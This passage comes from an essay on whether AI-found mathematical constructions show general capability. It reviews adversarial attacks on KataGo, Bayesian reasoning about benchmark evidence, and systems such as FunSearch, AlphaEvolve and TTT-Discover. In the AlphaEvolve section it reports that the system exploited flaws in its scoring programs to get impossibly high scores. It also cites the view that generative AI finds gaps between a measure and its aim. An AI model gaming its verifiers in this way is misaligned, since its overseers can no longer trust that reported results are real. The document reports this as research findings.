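Attacks did require more resources against the defences, and some succeeded less often when the defender searched more. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games once the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. But each defended program had learned to stop the particular rings it had seen, while people who understand one ring find the variations about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. Training only against copies of itself does little to make a program explore positions that those copies never create, and the program can learn to judge whether a group is safe in a way that fails badly on rings.

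This is good evidence that superhuman results can come from a skill much narrower than the results suggest. KataGo's strength on ordinary positions did not extend even to every position in Go. It is weaker evidence about narrow systems in particular, because the same paper notes that image classifiers also fail badly on inputs designed to defeat them, as do large language models, which have a far wider range than KataGo. The failures were also hard to find, since the ring adversary needed about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training.

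Davis had seen something similar in the match that Kasparov won against Deep Blue. Kasparov stepped outside the game, worked out where the program was weak and played to that weakness. Davis thought this power of abstraction was Hofstadter's real subject, and that Hofstadter was "profoundly right" about it even though his forecast about chess programs was wrong. The KataGo case supports Davis only in part, because a machine found the program's weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it. Once the machine had found the weakness, people understood it well enough to exploit it themselves.

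A construction problem has no adversary, and a valid polynomial remains valid even if the solver has blind spots. But the experiments cast doubt on inferring the solver's other abilities from the polynomial.

### The argument applied to mathematics

People need creativity to find a construction that has defeated experts, just as they need it to play chess like a grandmaster. Deep Blue played at that level by searching through possible moves. Construction problems, like chess, have exact rules, quick trials and a clear result, so a machine may be able to solve them too without most of the abilities a mathematician uses. Its success would then be weak evidence that it could do other kinds of work. Epoch AI raises this possibility when it cautions that mathematics may turn out, like chess or Go, to be unusually easy for AI. Sceptics often cite Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans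 Moravec, which holds that tasks people find hard are often easy for computers, and vice versa.

A new mathematical construction does not show that its solver is good at anything else. Varoquaux suggests that nobody calls a calculator superintelligent partly because we learn nothing new from it, whereas the best Go players learned moves and strategies from AlphaZero that no one had known. Yet the system that made these discoveries could only play games.

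Go also weakens the argument that success must reflect taste wherever blind search is hopeless. Blind search cannot master Go either. AlphaZero succeeded because its network learned which moves were worth considering, which is close to what Epoch means by research taste. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network plays about as well as a top-100 European player even without search. But this taste applies only to Go positions, so a solver could likewise have taste in mathematical constructions without having it in chemistry.

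The comparison with Go is limited. KataGo acquired its taste from an enormous number of games, but no system can practise on the M₂₃ problem in that way, because every attempt fails until someone solves it. A system that shows taste there must have acquired it from other problems, presumably in mathematics. That suggests a wider skill than KataGo's, though it may still be limited to mathematics.

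The comparison with chess can also be used to dismiss any achievement, because someone can always say that the machine must have used a method that won't work for the next task. By that standard, only performance on the next task itself would count as evidence. How much a result should count depends on how closely the test resembles the work in question. Open construction problems are part of research mathematics, so they resemble that work closely, but they bear little resemblance to running a laboratory or advising a client.

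### Replies from the other side

On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, listed chess among the things that "have not heralded AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and said of Deep Blue's victory, "call that a loss". But he added that the techniques were still related to the goal AI researchers had been pursuing all along.

That is easier to see with AlphaZero than with Deep Blue. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, combined a language model with AlphaZero's kind of reinforcement learning and used a proof checker to supply the reward. A method developed for board games did help with mathematics, but researchers had to adapt it and train a new system, and no Go network learned to prove theorems. Burnham's point therefore supports treating success in one field as a sign of progress in AI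 research, but it gives much less reason to think that the successful system is general.

Burnham also thinks broad mixtures of tasks have been a reasonable guide to general capability. For him, the open question is whether doing well on one task will become strong evidence of doing well on another, as it roughly is for people. His colleague Tom Adamczewski is more doubtful. He says generalisation may itself have many dimensions, so an AI's ability to master a new video game might still be little evidence of how it would do as an office temp. On either view, a varied set of construction problems is better evidence than chess was, but the problems are still all one kind of task.

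Another reply is that a general-purpose language model cannot be narrow in the way Deep Blue was, because it visibly does other things. DeepMind built AlphaZero to play games, and it could do nothing else. Nobody built language models to find constructions, and a general-purpose model that finds one can usually also explain it, write the program that checks it and answer Davis's question about the bishop.

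This is correct about the system, but a model with broad abilities could still have a narrow skill. A historian with a pocket calculator can do arithmetic faster than any mathematician can by hand, but that speed doesn't indicate skill at history. Reinforcement learning against verifiers could similarly make a general-purpose model very good at constructions in a way that has little to do with its other abilities. If true, OpenAI's claim that its unit distance model had no special mathematical training would count against this explanation for that model, but developers rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to check.

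Burnham suggests using chess puzzles to test general reasoning. A general-purpose reasoner that can solve extremely hard mathematics, he says, ought to be able to work through a chess puzzle, and the laboratories presumably put less effort into training for chess. At the time of the podcast, when Claude Opus 4.6 was among the newest models, he saw only "halting progress" on Epoch's benchmark of such puzzles. That fits the suspicion that mathematical skill had advanced further than general reasoning, though a weakness at reading chess positions could produce the same result. He would like such a test to stay fairly obscure, because he thinks developers have already trained too directly for ARC-AGI, a better-known set of puzzles meant to measure general reasoning.

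## The case for judging the method, not the score

The arguments from research taste and from chess both start from the fact that a system solved a problem. A third view is that this fact shows little until we know how the system did it. The same polynomial could come from a new idea, a forgotten paper or a month of computer search, and each would be evidence of a different ability.

In his commentary for Epoch AI on FrontierMath: Open Problems, Thomas Bloom writes that no single number will capture how well AI has done, and he encourages readers to "not just view the scorecard" but to study the methods and what experts say about them. He would ask whether a method is new or combines existing ideas, whether it solves other problems, and whether it changes how mathematicians understand an area or is a collection of tricks that work only once. Bloom says that AI's progress so far has come from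 existing ideas, often used in creative and unexpected ways. Mathematicians specialise so heavily that there are many gaps between the things they know, and AI has been very good at filling them. He wants to know whether it can also go beyond what is known, which a count of solved problems can't show.

Daniel Litt writes in the same commentary that what the benchmark shows about AI will be "much more easily understood in retrospect". Several of its problems ask for an object that beats an existing record, and readers can tell only from the solution whether a model did something new or just used more computing power. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he says that a solved problem is partly a sign that the AI is capable and partly a sign that the problem was easy. The same is true when people solve problems. He and Aaron Landesman solved a 40-year-old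 problem but did not publish the result in the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal, because the solution turned out not to be that interesting.

### Five caveats published in advance

Someone determined not to be impressed by a solution can always decide afterwards that the problem was easy, and Litt says there is a "huge temptation" to move the goalposts. To limit this, Epoch AI published five caveats at the pilot's launch, when it knew of no solution to any of the problems. Each caveat describes a way a success could mean less than it seems to.

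When a person and an AI collaborate, the AI typically works out some examples and the person generalises them into a full solution. Epoch AI said it would look at who did the conceptual part. If the person chose the approach, the solution may show that the AI can carry one out, but it is no evidence that the AI can choose one. Even those involved can find it hard to say who did what. Epoch counted the M₂₃ polynomial as a human solution after one of its authors said that a sharp line would be practically impossible to draw.

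If an existing result supplies most of a solution, the AI system has mainly shown that it can find that result and see that it applies. This skill is useful in any field with a large literature, but it gives little reason to expect success on problems where the literature doesn't help. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe a spectrum from reproducing a solution in the training data to recombining known techniques. They warn that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one.

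If a company solves a problem by running its model's search program on a supercomputer, this shows that the model can design a search, but perhaps not that it has much mathematical insight. Litt objects to dismissing such work. He cites the four colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof relied on a computer to check a huge number of cases, and he thinks people who say nobody cares about it are wrong. His interviewer, Greg Burnham, agreed that this was legitimate mathematics but doubted that a solution with no new ideas was relevant to forecasting AI capabilities. Both can be right, because a result can be good mathematics and still reveal little about the system that produced it.

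A faulty verifier may accept an object that falls short of what the mathematician had in mind. The system may then have solved a much easier problem, which could remove nearly all of the evidence of general capability. AI systems may be especially likely to solve the easier problem. The mathematician Terence Tao argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that generative AI is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure.

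Epoch would have liked a random sample of all unsolved problems, but it uses ones that a program can check, and AI may be better suited to those. Even if an AI works alone, has a new idea and satisfies a perfect verifier, its solution would be good evidence of skill at constructions but weaker evidence of other abilities. Studying the solution cannot fix this, because the missing evidence is about other kinds of work.

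### How much a success should change one's mind

*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, recommends treating benchmark results as a problem of inference and stating the assumptions behind it. Bayes' rule does this for the question here. Suppose that a system is either general or narrow, where "narrow" means good at constructions and little else. Then, after it solves a problem:

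posterior odds = prior odds × P(success if general) / P(success if narrow)

The prior odds are the odds of "general" against "narrow" before the success, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Even odds mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 mean 75%. The fraction on the right measures how strongly the success favours "general".

All the probabilities below are invented. Both examples start from even odds:

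| | A problem that specialised search often solves | A problem that specialised search rarely solves |
|---|---|---|
| P(success if general) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| P(success if narrow) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 12 |
| Probability of "general" after a success | about 55% | about 92% |

If a general system is equally likely to solve two problems, success on the one a narrow system is less likely to solve is stronger evidence of general capability. Solving a problem that has defeated mathematicians for decades is therefore only weak evidence if a purpose-built search program could probably have solved it too. Researchers can estimate how likely that is by running such programs on the same problem.

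The starting odds matter too. Someone who initially gave the system a 10% chance of being general would begin with odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 12 would raise these to 12 to 9, or a probability of about 57%.

The caveats reduce the ratio by giving narrow systems other ways to succeed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the second problem has a shortcut, such as a faulty verifier, that would let either kind of system pass. A general system now succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and a narrow one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. The ratio falls from 12 to about 4.4, and the probability that a successful system is general falls from 92% to about 82%. The score is the same whether or not the system used a shortcut, so someone has to examine the solution to find out. If the system used the shortcut, the probability returns to 50%, because both kinds of system would have passed.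 If there was no shortcut, it rises to 92%.

Unreported failures, which already made OpenAI's ten results hard to interpret, have a similar effect. Tao writes that most of the public evidence about AI in mathematics did not come from controlled conditions, and that developers often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing power or the amount of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom call an announcement of successes without the number of attempts "a numerator without a denominator". Suppose a company tries 20 problems of the second type and announces only that it has solved one. A narrow system with a 5% chance on each would solve at least one about 64% of the time, if the attempts are independent, and a general system almost certainly would. A success is then only about 1.6 times as likely from a general system as from a narrow one, which raises the probability of "general" from 50%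 to just 61%.

It is also hard to decide what "narrow" includes. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains this difficulty with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which supports the claim that all emeralds are green. But Goodman defined "grue" to mean green if first examined before a certain date and blue if first examined later. Before that date, every emerald examined also fits the claim that all emeralds are grue. The two claims differ only about emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

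Reynolds applies this to benchmarks. A model that answers a set of legal questions correctly might be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at questions that come with the relevant text. More questions of the same kind may not show which is true. Similarly, a list of solved constructions could come from a system that is generally capable, one that is excellent at all mathematics, or one that is excellent only at constructions.

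Success on problems that resist search is limited evidence of general capability. It makes a simple search program an unlikely explanation, but a language model trained heavily on constructions might still do well on these problems. If that specialist would solve each problem as often as a general system, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of further constructions would favour one explanation over the other.

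### Difficulties in judging the method

The calculation assumes that someone can find out how the system succeeded, and often only the developer can. Tao says current AI tools, particularly proprietary ones, are quite opaque about how they solve problems. Human authors can describe their false starts, and the awkward parts of a proof often show where they struggled. A polished AI proof may present the routine and difficult steps as if equally easy. Without a record of the model's attempts, an observer may have to settle for something like the 82% in the example.

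Litt suggests two ways to judge AI proofs fairly. One is to ask whether a proof would be exciting if a person had written it. The other is to review solutions against a set of criteria, such as how many new results have used their ideas five years later. He gives the example of a proof about finite fields that introduced the polynomial method, which became hugely influential. He would expect nothing to come from a laborious solution to a competition problem.

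Five years is a long time to wait to judge an AI system, since developers will probably have replaced it by then. The criterion also measures how important a method is to mathematics, rather than how wide a range of tasks the solver can handle. AlphaZero, for example, found new strategies for Go but could only play board games. Bloom's questions about new methods have the same limitation. Judging general capability also requires asking whether a narrow system could have found the same method.

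### Do the results need to generalise?

Burnham avoids much of this by claiming less for the benchmark. On Epoch AI's podcast, he says there is "no generalization required" for an individual open problem, because some mathematician wants it solved. If an AI finds a new Hadamard matrix, mathematicians have the matrix regardless of what else the AI can do. A benchmark made of tasks that people already care about is useful even if success on it predicts nothing else.

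Adamczewski, who co-wrote *FrontierMath Erdős* with Bloom, doubts the general question is worth asking. He doesn't find the term AGI very useful, because AI systems are much better at some things than others and could have huge effects on society before they can do almost everything people can. He would rather decide which capabilities matter and build benchmarks for those.

Even on this view, the method can matter. Litt distinguishes problems whose solutions have consequences from "sinks", which mainly test whether mathematicians understand a subject. Solving a sink is valuable because of the understanding it takes, and an object that nobody can explain may provide very little understanding. Tao argues more broadly that solving problems used to go along with mathematics' other goals, such as developing techniques and training students, so mathematicians could use it as a proxy for them.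 He warns that this proxy may fail if AI developers optimise too hard for the number of solutions.

The main objection to Burnham's view is that people have to extrapolate to plan. A company deciding whom to hire, or a government preparing for job losses, needs to know about work that no mathematical benchmark includes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that developers present language models as general-purpose systems while users usually care about particular tasks, so capability tests need to be informative about many tasks. In the podcast discussion, Burnham's colleagues said it is hard to tell which tasks are similar enough to a benchmark for its results to apply. They also gave examples of extrapolation going wrong. OpenAI's GDPval, a set of tasks from many professions, was meant to be an early indicator of automation, but its scores don't seem to match the productivity statistics.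 Adamczewski said that in 2020 he would have expected AI that could answer half of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to affect the economy far more than it did.

Burnham replies that people should draw more modest conclusions and choose benchmarks closer to what they want to know. High scores on GDPval should show that AI can do self-contained tasks from a wide range of digital work. He thinks it would have been foolish to expect them to show that AI can replace whole jobs, because each task comes with the necessary documents and usually requires a single document as output. Reynolds also argues that every step from a score to a practical claim needs its own evidence. He cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of made-up answers because of the tools' design. A later evaluation found made-up answers to more than 17% of queries.

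This reply works well when someone can test the task directly. A hospital that wants to use an AI system can try it on the hospital's own records and ignore its mathematical results. But plans often concern future systems, or tasks too long or costly to test, so some extrapolation is unavoidable. Burnham suggests checking how far extrapolation is justified by keeping two very different benchmarks hidden, such as one of dull office work and one of video games, and seeing whether AI improves on both at the same time. He admits that the results could still mislead, because a developer might have bought training tasks that happened to resemble one of the benchmarks.

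## How programs built to search for constructions work

People have built several kinds of narrow program for finding constructions, and some have set records. The oldest involve no machine learning.

### Conventional search

A satisfiability solver takes a list of yes-or-no variables and the rules that connect them, and looks for values that satisfy every rule. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver records the cause and avoids repeating it. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to split the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². They also proved by computer that no such split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

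Simulated annealing is hill-climbing that sometimes accepts a change for the worse, fairly often at first and then less and less often. On the 5 by 5 grid from the first section, it could remove points from the five-point dead end and then reach six. In 1989 Geoffrey Exoo used annealing to colour the 861 links among 42 points in two colours so that no five points have all the links between them in the same colour. The program needed only the rules of the problem and a way to count violations.

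The 2025 survey *Computer-assisted graph theory* argues that mathematicians underuse such methods and shows that fairly simple computing can fill some gaps in the literature. Some problems may therefore be open mainly because nobody has run a suitable program on them.

### Programs that learn where to look

In 2021 the mathematician Adam Zsolt Wagner used reinforcement learning to look for counterexamples to published conjectures. For a conjecture about graphs, a small neural network built each graph by going through the possible links between points and including or leaving out each one. A program scored the finished graphs by how close they came to violating the conjecture. Wagner then trained the network to imitate the choices behind the best-scoring graphs, and repeated the process. One conjecture gave a minimum for the sum of two measures of a connected graph, and the network produced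 a 19-point graph whose sum was below that minimum.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor, from 2022, adapted the AlphaZero method to matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 2 by 2 tables of numbers takes eight multiplications by the usual method, but Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that seven are enough. Applied recursively, his method needs 49 for 4 by 4 tables. AlphaTensor treated the search for a scheme with fewer multiplications as a single-player game that penalized each multiplication, and it found a scheme for 4 by 4 tables that needs only 47 in arithmetic modulo 2.

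Neither system could read a sentence or answer a question about graphs, so their results show that a machine can find new constructions without general capability. They don't show that a narrow program can find every kind of construction, and in both cases a person had to turn the problem into a sequence of small choices that a network could learn.

### FunSearch and the eight-dimensional cap set

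FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, added a language model. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which resemble the sets on the 5 by 5 grid but use coordinates 0, 1 and 2 with arithmetic modulo 3. No three distinct points in a cap set may sum to zero in every coordinate. In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points. These points have about 10⁷⁷⁹ subsets of size 512, according to *X-evolve* (2025), which describes a later program of the same kind.

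FunSearch didn't search through these subsets directly. It searched for a short program that describes a good one. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) and *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person writes a fixed program that builds a set. It goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless that would create a forbidden triple.
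2. A second program, the priority function, gives every point a number. This is the only part that changes.
3. The verifier runs both programs and scores the priority function by the size of the resulting set.
4. FunSearch puts high-scoring priority functions into a prompt, and the language model writes a new one in a similar style.
5. The verifier scores the new function. FunSearch keeps the good ones and returns to step 4.

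Suppose that the priority function counts how many of a point's coordinates are not 2. In two dimensions, the builder starts with the four points that contain no 2: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). These form a valid set, and the builder then has to skip everything else. For example, (0,2) adds up to zero with (0,0) and (0,1). Four is the maximum in two dimensions, so this simple rule is perfect there. In three dimensions it gives 8 points, and the maximum is 9. In eight dimensions it gives 2⁸ = 256, which is far from the best:

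| Method in eight dimensions | Points |
|---|---|
| Prefer points without a 2 | 256 |
| Combine the best six-dimensional set (112) with the best two-dimensional set (4) | 448 |
| Record before FunSearch | 496 |
| FunSearch's best priority function | 512 |

A computer can check the record's 130,816 pairs of points almost instantly. Finding the record took about 2.5 million samples from the language model, according to *QUBE* (2024).

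*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* considers the claim that the cap set search was another instance of brute force. In one sense it can't have been, because it made only 2.5 million attempts and there are 10⁷⁷⁹ candidate sets. But that is still far more attempts than any mathematician makes, and nearly all of them were discarded. The search needed so few because it looked among short programs instead of among all possible sets. A program of 10 to 20 lines can only produce a set with some pattern, and good cap sets apparently have one.

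People also found patterns in FunSearch's solutions and decided how to use them. In an account quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers describe using the solutions to discover symmetries, then restricting the search to sets with those symmetries. That soon led to the largest improvement in 20 years in a related bound on how fast cap sets can grow as dimensions are added.

Later systems, including *X-evolve*, have matched the 512 points. These matches are weaker evidence than the original result because, as *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* points out, any language model trained after FunSearch's publication may have seen the record-breaking program.

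### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, keeps the same cycle of editing, running and scoring programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model edits | One function of 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
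| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from a stronger model | None | Some |
| What the prompt contains | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, background and feedback |

The larger change is in what the programs do. One example problem is to connect 50 points with as many links as possible without forming triangles or cycles of length four. A conventional program can add or remove a link and check the result almost instantly, so it can test millions of graphs in the time a language model takes to write one program. If each of the model's programs produced only one graph, the conventional program could win on speed alone.

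In AlphaEvolve's "search mode", the language model writes programs that search for the object. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and is scored on that object. One slow call to the model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Each new program also starts from the best object found so far. Programs that explore widely tend to do best early in a run, and programs that make small refinements do best later, so the final object may come from a chain of different searches. The drawback is that nobody may be able to explain why the search worked.

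AlphaEvolve can also run in a "generalizer mode", in which it searches for a program that builds a good object at every size and scores each program on a range of sizes. Georgiev and colleagues found this harder but more rewarding. In one problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve produced a construction that works for infinitely many primes, but it could not prove this. A second system, Deep Think, derived a proof and a formula for the size of the set, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean.

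### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including Terence Tao and Wagner, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered the best known construction in most cases and improved on it in several. They set out to report every problem they tried, including brief attempts and failures, so their study avoids the selective reporting that weakens many announcements. However, some of the problems already had proven answers, so AlphaEvolve could at best match the literature on them.

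These are some of the results, including several where it fell short:

| Quantity | Better is | Best known | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 |
| Difference-basis constant | Lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390, after a large hint |
| A constant from Fourier analysis (an uncertainty principle) | Lower | 0.3102 | 0.3216 |
| Hardy–Littlewood maximal constant | Higher | 1.5675 (exact) | 1.5080, or about 1.533 with hints |
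| An elementary lower bound on how common primes are | Higher | 0.9926 | 0.938 |

For the last of these, the researchers deliberately made the task harder by withholding the problem's identity from AlphaEvolve. It still found constructions based on the Möbius function, which is the right idea. It also failed to find counterexamples to several famous conjectures, including Sidorenko's about graphs and Crouzeix's about matrices, but this is weak evidence about its ability because the conjectures may be true.

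Ordinary methods could sometimes match AlphaEvolve's gains. On one inequality about how a function overlaps with itself, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Christopher Boyer and Zane Kun Li independently reached 0.9016 using gradient-based search, which repeatedly adjusts a candidate in the direction that improves it fastest. The AlphaEvolve team then ran their system for longer, and it also found gradient methods, refined them and reached 0.961. Georgiev and colleagues say that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the individual improvements. They considered the scale new. A problem usually took at most a few hours to set up, and the same system could then work on it without close supervision.

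AlphaEvolve used the same cycle for all 67 problems, and a person had to supply a scoring program for each. A system can therefore set records in several branches of mathematics and still be unable to start on a problem that has no scoring program. This matters for the argument that a single trick can't easily explain success across many fields.

In one case, the researchers used AlphaEvolve to confirm what they believed was the full range of two parameters for which an inequality about polynomials holds. The polynomials it found left open a slightly larger range than the researchers expected, because they had overlooked a consequence of requiring the polynomial's roots to add up to zero. The researchers conjectured two inequalities from these results, and another mathematician later proved both.

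Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had discovered because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### How much came from people

AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the prompt. The difference-basis problem shows how much an expert's hint can contribute. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} gives every difference from 1 to 6. The score is the square of the set's size divided by n, and lower is better. This example scores 16/6, or about 2.67. The record was a set of 128 numbers that covers everything up to 6,166, for a score of 2.6571. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat it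 on its own, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it working code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction.

A smaller hint had a large effect on the search for Nikodym sets, another type of set defined by the lines it contains. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. With no hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q of the plane's q² points. The researchers then told it, without explaining how, that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, and it eventually found several ways to do this, a much better result for large q. On an open problem, nobody knows whether the better object exists, so nobody can truthfully give that hint. If the prompt reveals the target, tests on solved problems may therefore overstate what such a program would do alone.

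The scoring program matters just as much. For the spheres in 11 dimensions, the researchers fixed the number of spheres and scored each arrangement by their total overlap, so moving two overlapping spheres slightly apart improved the score. Counting the spheres that fit would have given the search little guidance, because nearly every small adjustment leaves that count unchanged. A total overlap of effectively zero meant success, and a further argument then turned the approximate positions into an exact arrangement.

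AlphaEvolve also exploited mistakes in the scoring. On the first problem the team tried, it could propose any function, and a program estimated the relevant integrals numerically. Every time, it ended up with a highly irregular function for which the estimate was so inaccurate that the score was impossibly high. In later problems the researchers allowed only step functions with fixed step sizes. They describe other cases where a verifier checked a condition at a limited number of points and AlphaEvolve found objects that violated it between those points.

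### Training a model on one problem

In AlphaEvolve, only the prompts improve during a run, and the language model stays the same. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which takes hill-climbing further by also training the model on a single problem as it tries to solve that problem.

A run has 50 steps. At each step the model, usually OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, writes 512 programs, each of which builds or improves a construction. A verifier scores the results, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) before the next step. New attempts start from earlier solutions, chosen by nearly the same rule that AlphaZero uses to choose moves. The main difference is that this rule ranks a starting point by the best result it has led to, while AlphaZero uses the average.

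The training also favours the best result over the average. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 2. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each attempt's weight is proportional to its reward, so the best one gets 2/5, or 40%, of the total weight. TTT-Discover makes the weight proportional to e^(βR), where R is the reward and β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. With β = 2, the four values are 7.4, 7.4, 7.4 and 54.6, and the best attempt gets 71%. This would be a poor way to train a model that has to be reliable, but a search for constructions needs only one record-breaking result, even if most of the other attempts are bad.

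A run costs about $500. The table compares the results on three problems in which a step function proves a bound. "Independent attempts" means 25,600 separate tries by the untrained model, the same number that TTT-Discover makes in total. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve:

| | Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) |
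|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, later version | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| Independent attempts, gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve, gpt-oss-120b | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |

TTT-Discover set records on the first two problems but not on the third. It also matched the best known results for packing circles in a square. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that its gain on the Erdős problem was 16 times AlphaEvolve's. Both gains were small, however. The true value is at least 0.379005, and the two gains together closed less than 3% of the gap between that limit and the best human result.

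A similar system, ThetaEvolve, had already improved AlphaEvolve's 1.50317 to 1.50314, but it started from AlphaEvolve's construction. TTT-Discover started from scratch, and nobody intervened during the run.

This is about as far from training a language model for general capability as one can get. According to the paper, the model has to solve only the problem it is given and need not generalise to others. But the model started with broad abilities, and without its knowledge of programming and optimisation the training would have achieved little.

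So far the method also needs a graded score, which rules out a search like the one for the M₂₃ polynomial.

### Where the skill lies

Researchers can test how much each part of such a system contributes by running an ablation, an experiment that removes or weakens a part and measures the difference. If finding a construction depends on the language model's general ability, a weaker model should do much worse.

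Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong language model with a cheaper one on the first autocorrelation inequality. The cheaper model cost about 15 times less for each token it read and 30 times less for each token it wrote. It needed about twice as many calls, so it cost less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. Runs that used only the strong model sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in the cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model's odd suggestions added variety. However, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions for Nikodym sets. The researchers suspect that a stronger model helps more when a problem needs deeper mathematical insight.

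After training on each problem, Qwen3-8B beat the best human result in the table on both autocorrelation inequalities, but not on the Erdős problem. With the same training, gpt-oss-120b, a far larger model, got better results than Qwen3-8B on all three.

The independent attempts are a different ablation because they remove both the training and the reuse of earlier solutions. On the Erdős problem, 25,600 separate attempts by an open model beat both AlphaEvolve's record and OpenEvolve, although the comparison with OpenEvolve is a little unfair because its prompts grew so long that many responses were cut off. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the independent attempts fell just short of the human record.

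Each attempt could run a program for up to ten minutes, so 25,600 attempts could use up to 178 days of computing on a single machine. TTT-Discover's winning program for the Erdős problem combined gradient descent with random hill-climbing and simulated annealing. The language model chose and combined these standard methods, which then found the numbers.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed the two parts separately only for a programming task, in which the aim was to make a calculation run as fast as possible on a graphics chip:

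| Version | Best time, in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Full system | 1,203 |
| Reuses earlier solutions, no training | 2,061 |
| Trains the model, no reuse | 5,274 |
| Neither | 5,352 |
| Best human program | 1,371 |

Reusing earlier solutions made a larger difference than training. Training alone achieved almost nothing, but adding it to the version with reuse took that version past the best human-written program. According to the paper, more tuning might have improved the reduced versions. It is also unclear how far the result applies to mathematics, where independent attempts did much better.

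The language model contributes knowledge that blind search lacks. When AlphaEvolve worked on classical inequalities whose best functions are bell curves, it proposed a bell curve within a couple of tries, whereas a conventional optimiser would have produced a long list of numbers approximating one. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to the model recognising the problem. Such knowledge is broad, but on these problems using it amounted to recalling a known answer.

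### Problems that resist search

Some construction problems may be too hard for search programs. Zhang tested this for the families in *The Endless Exam* by giving the benchmark's search programs 600 seconds instead of 10. In eight of the fourteen families, the extra time improved the baseline by less than 10% on every instance measured. Strong constructions in these families come from combining smaller objects, from lattices or from other mathematical structure. Five other families may benefit from direct search, and the extra time helped more with the problem of spreading points so that no three form a small triangle.

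Cap sets in ten dimensions are in one of the resistant families. The ten-second search finds 1,140 points, a standard construction gives 2,240, and the published record is 2,432. Since Zhang's baseline takes the better of the two methods, the search would have to nearly double its result before the baseline changed, so the test could miss rapid improvement in the search. The colouring problem for seven colours is clearer, because the search and the baseline both reach 1,093. A 10% gain there would give about 1,202, still well below the published 1,696.

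Zhang adds that the results apply only to the search programs tested. Cap sets belong to a family of problems that resists search, yet FunSearch set its record on them by searching among programs that describe sets. A problem may resist one kind of search but not another, so calling it "search-resistant" doesn't mean that solving it takes a mathematician's insight. The same applies to the HorizonMath benchmark (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*). It was designed to resist standard algorithms and naive search, but a program like AlphaEvolve is neither.

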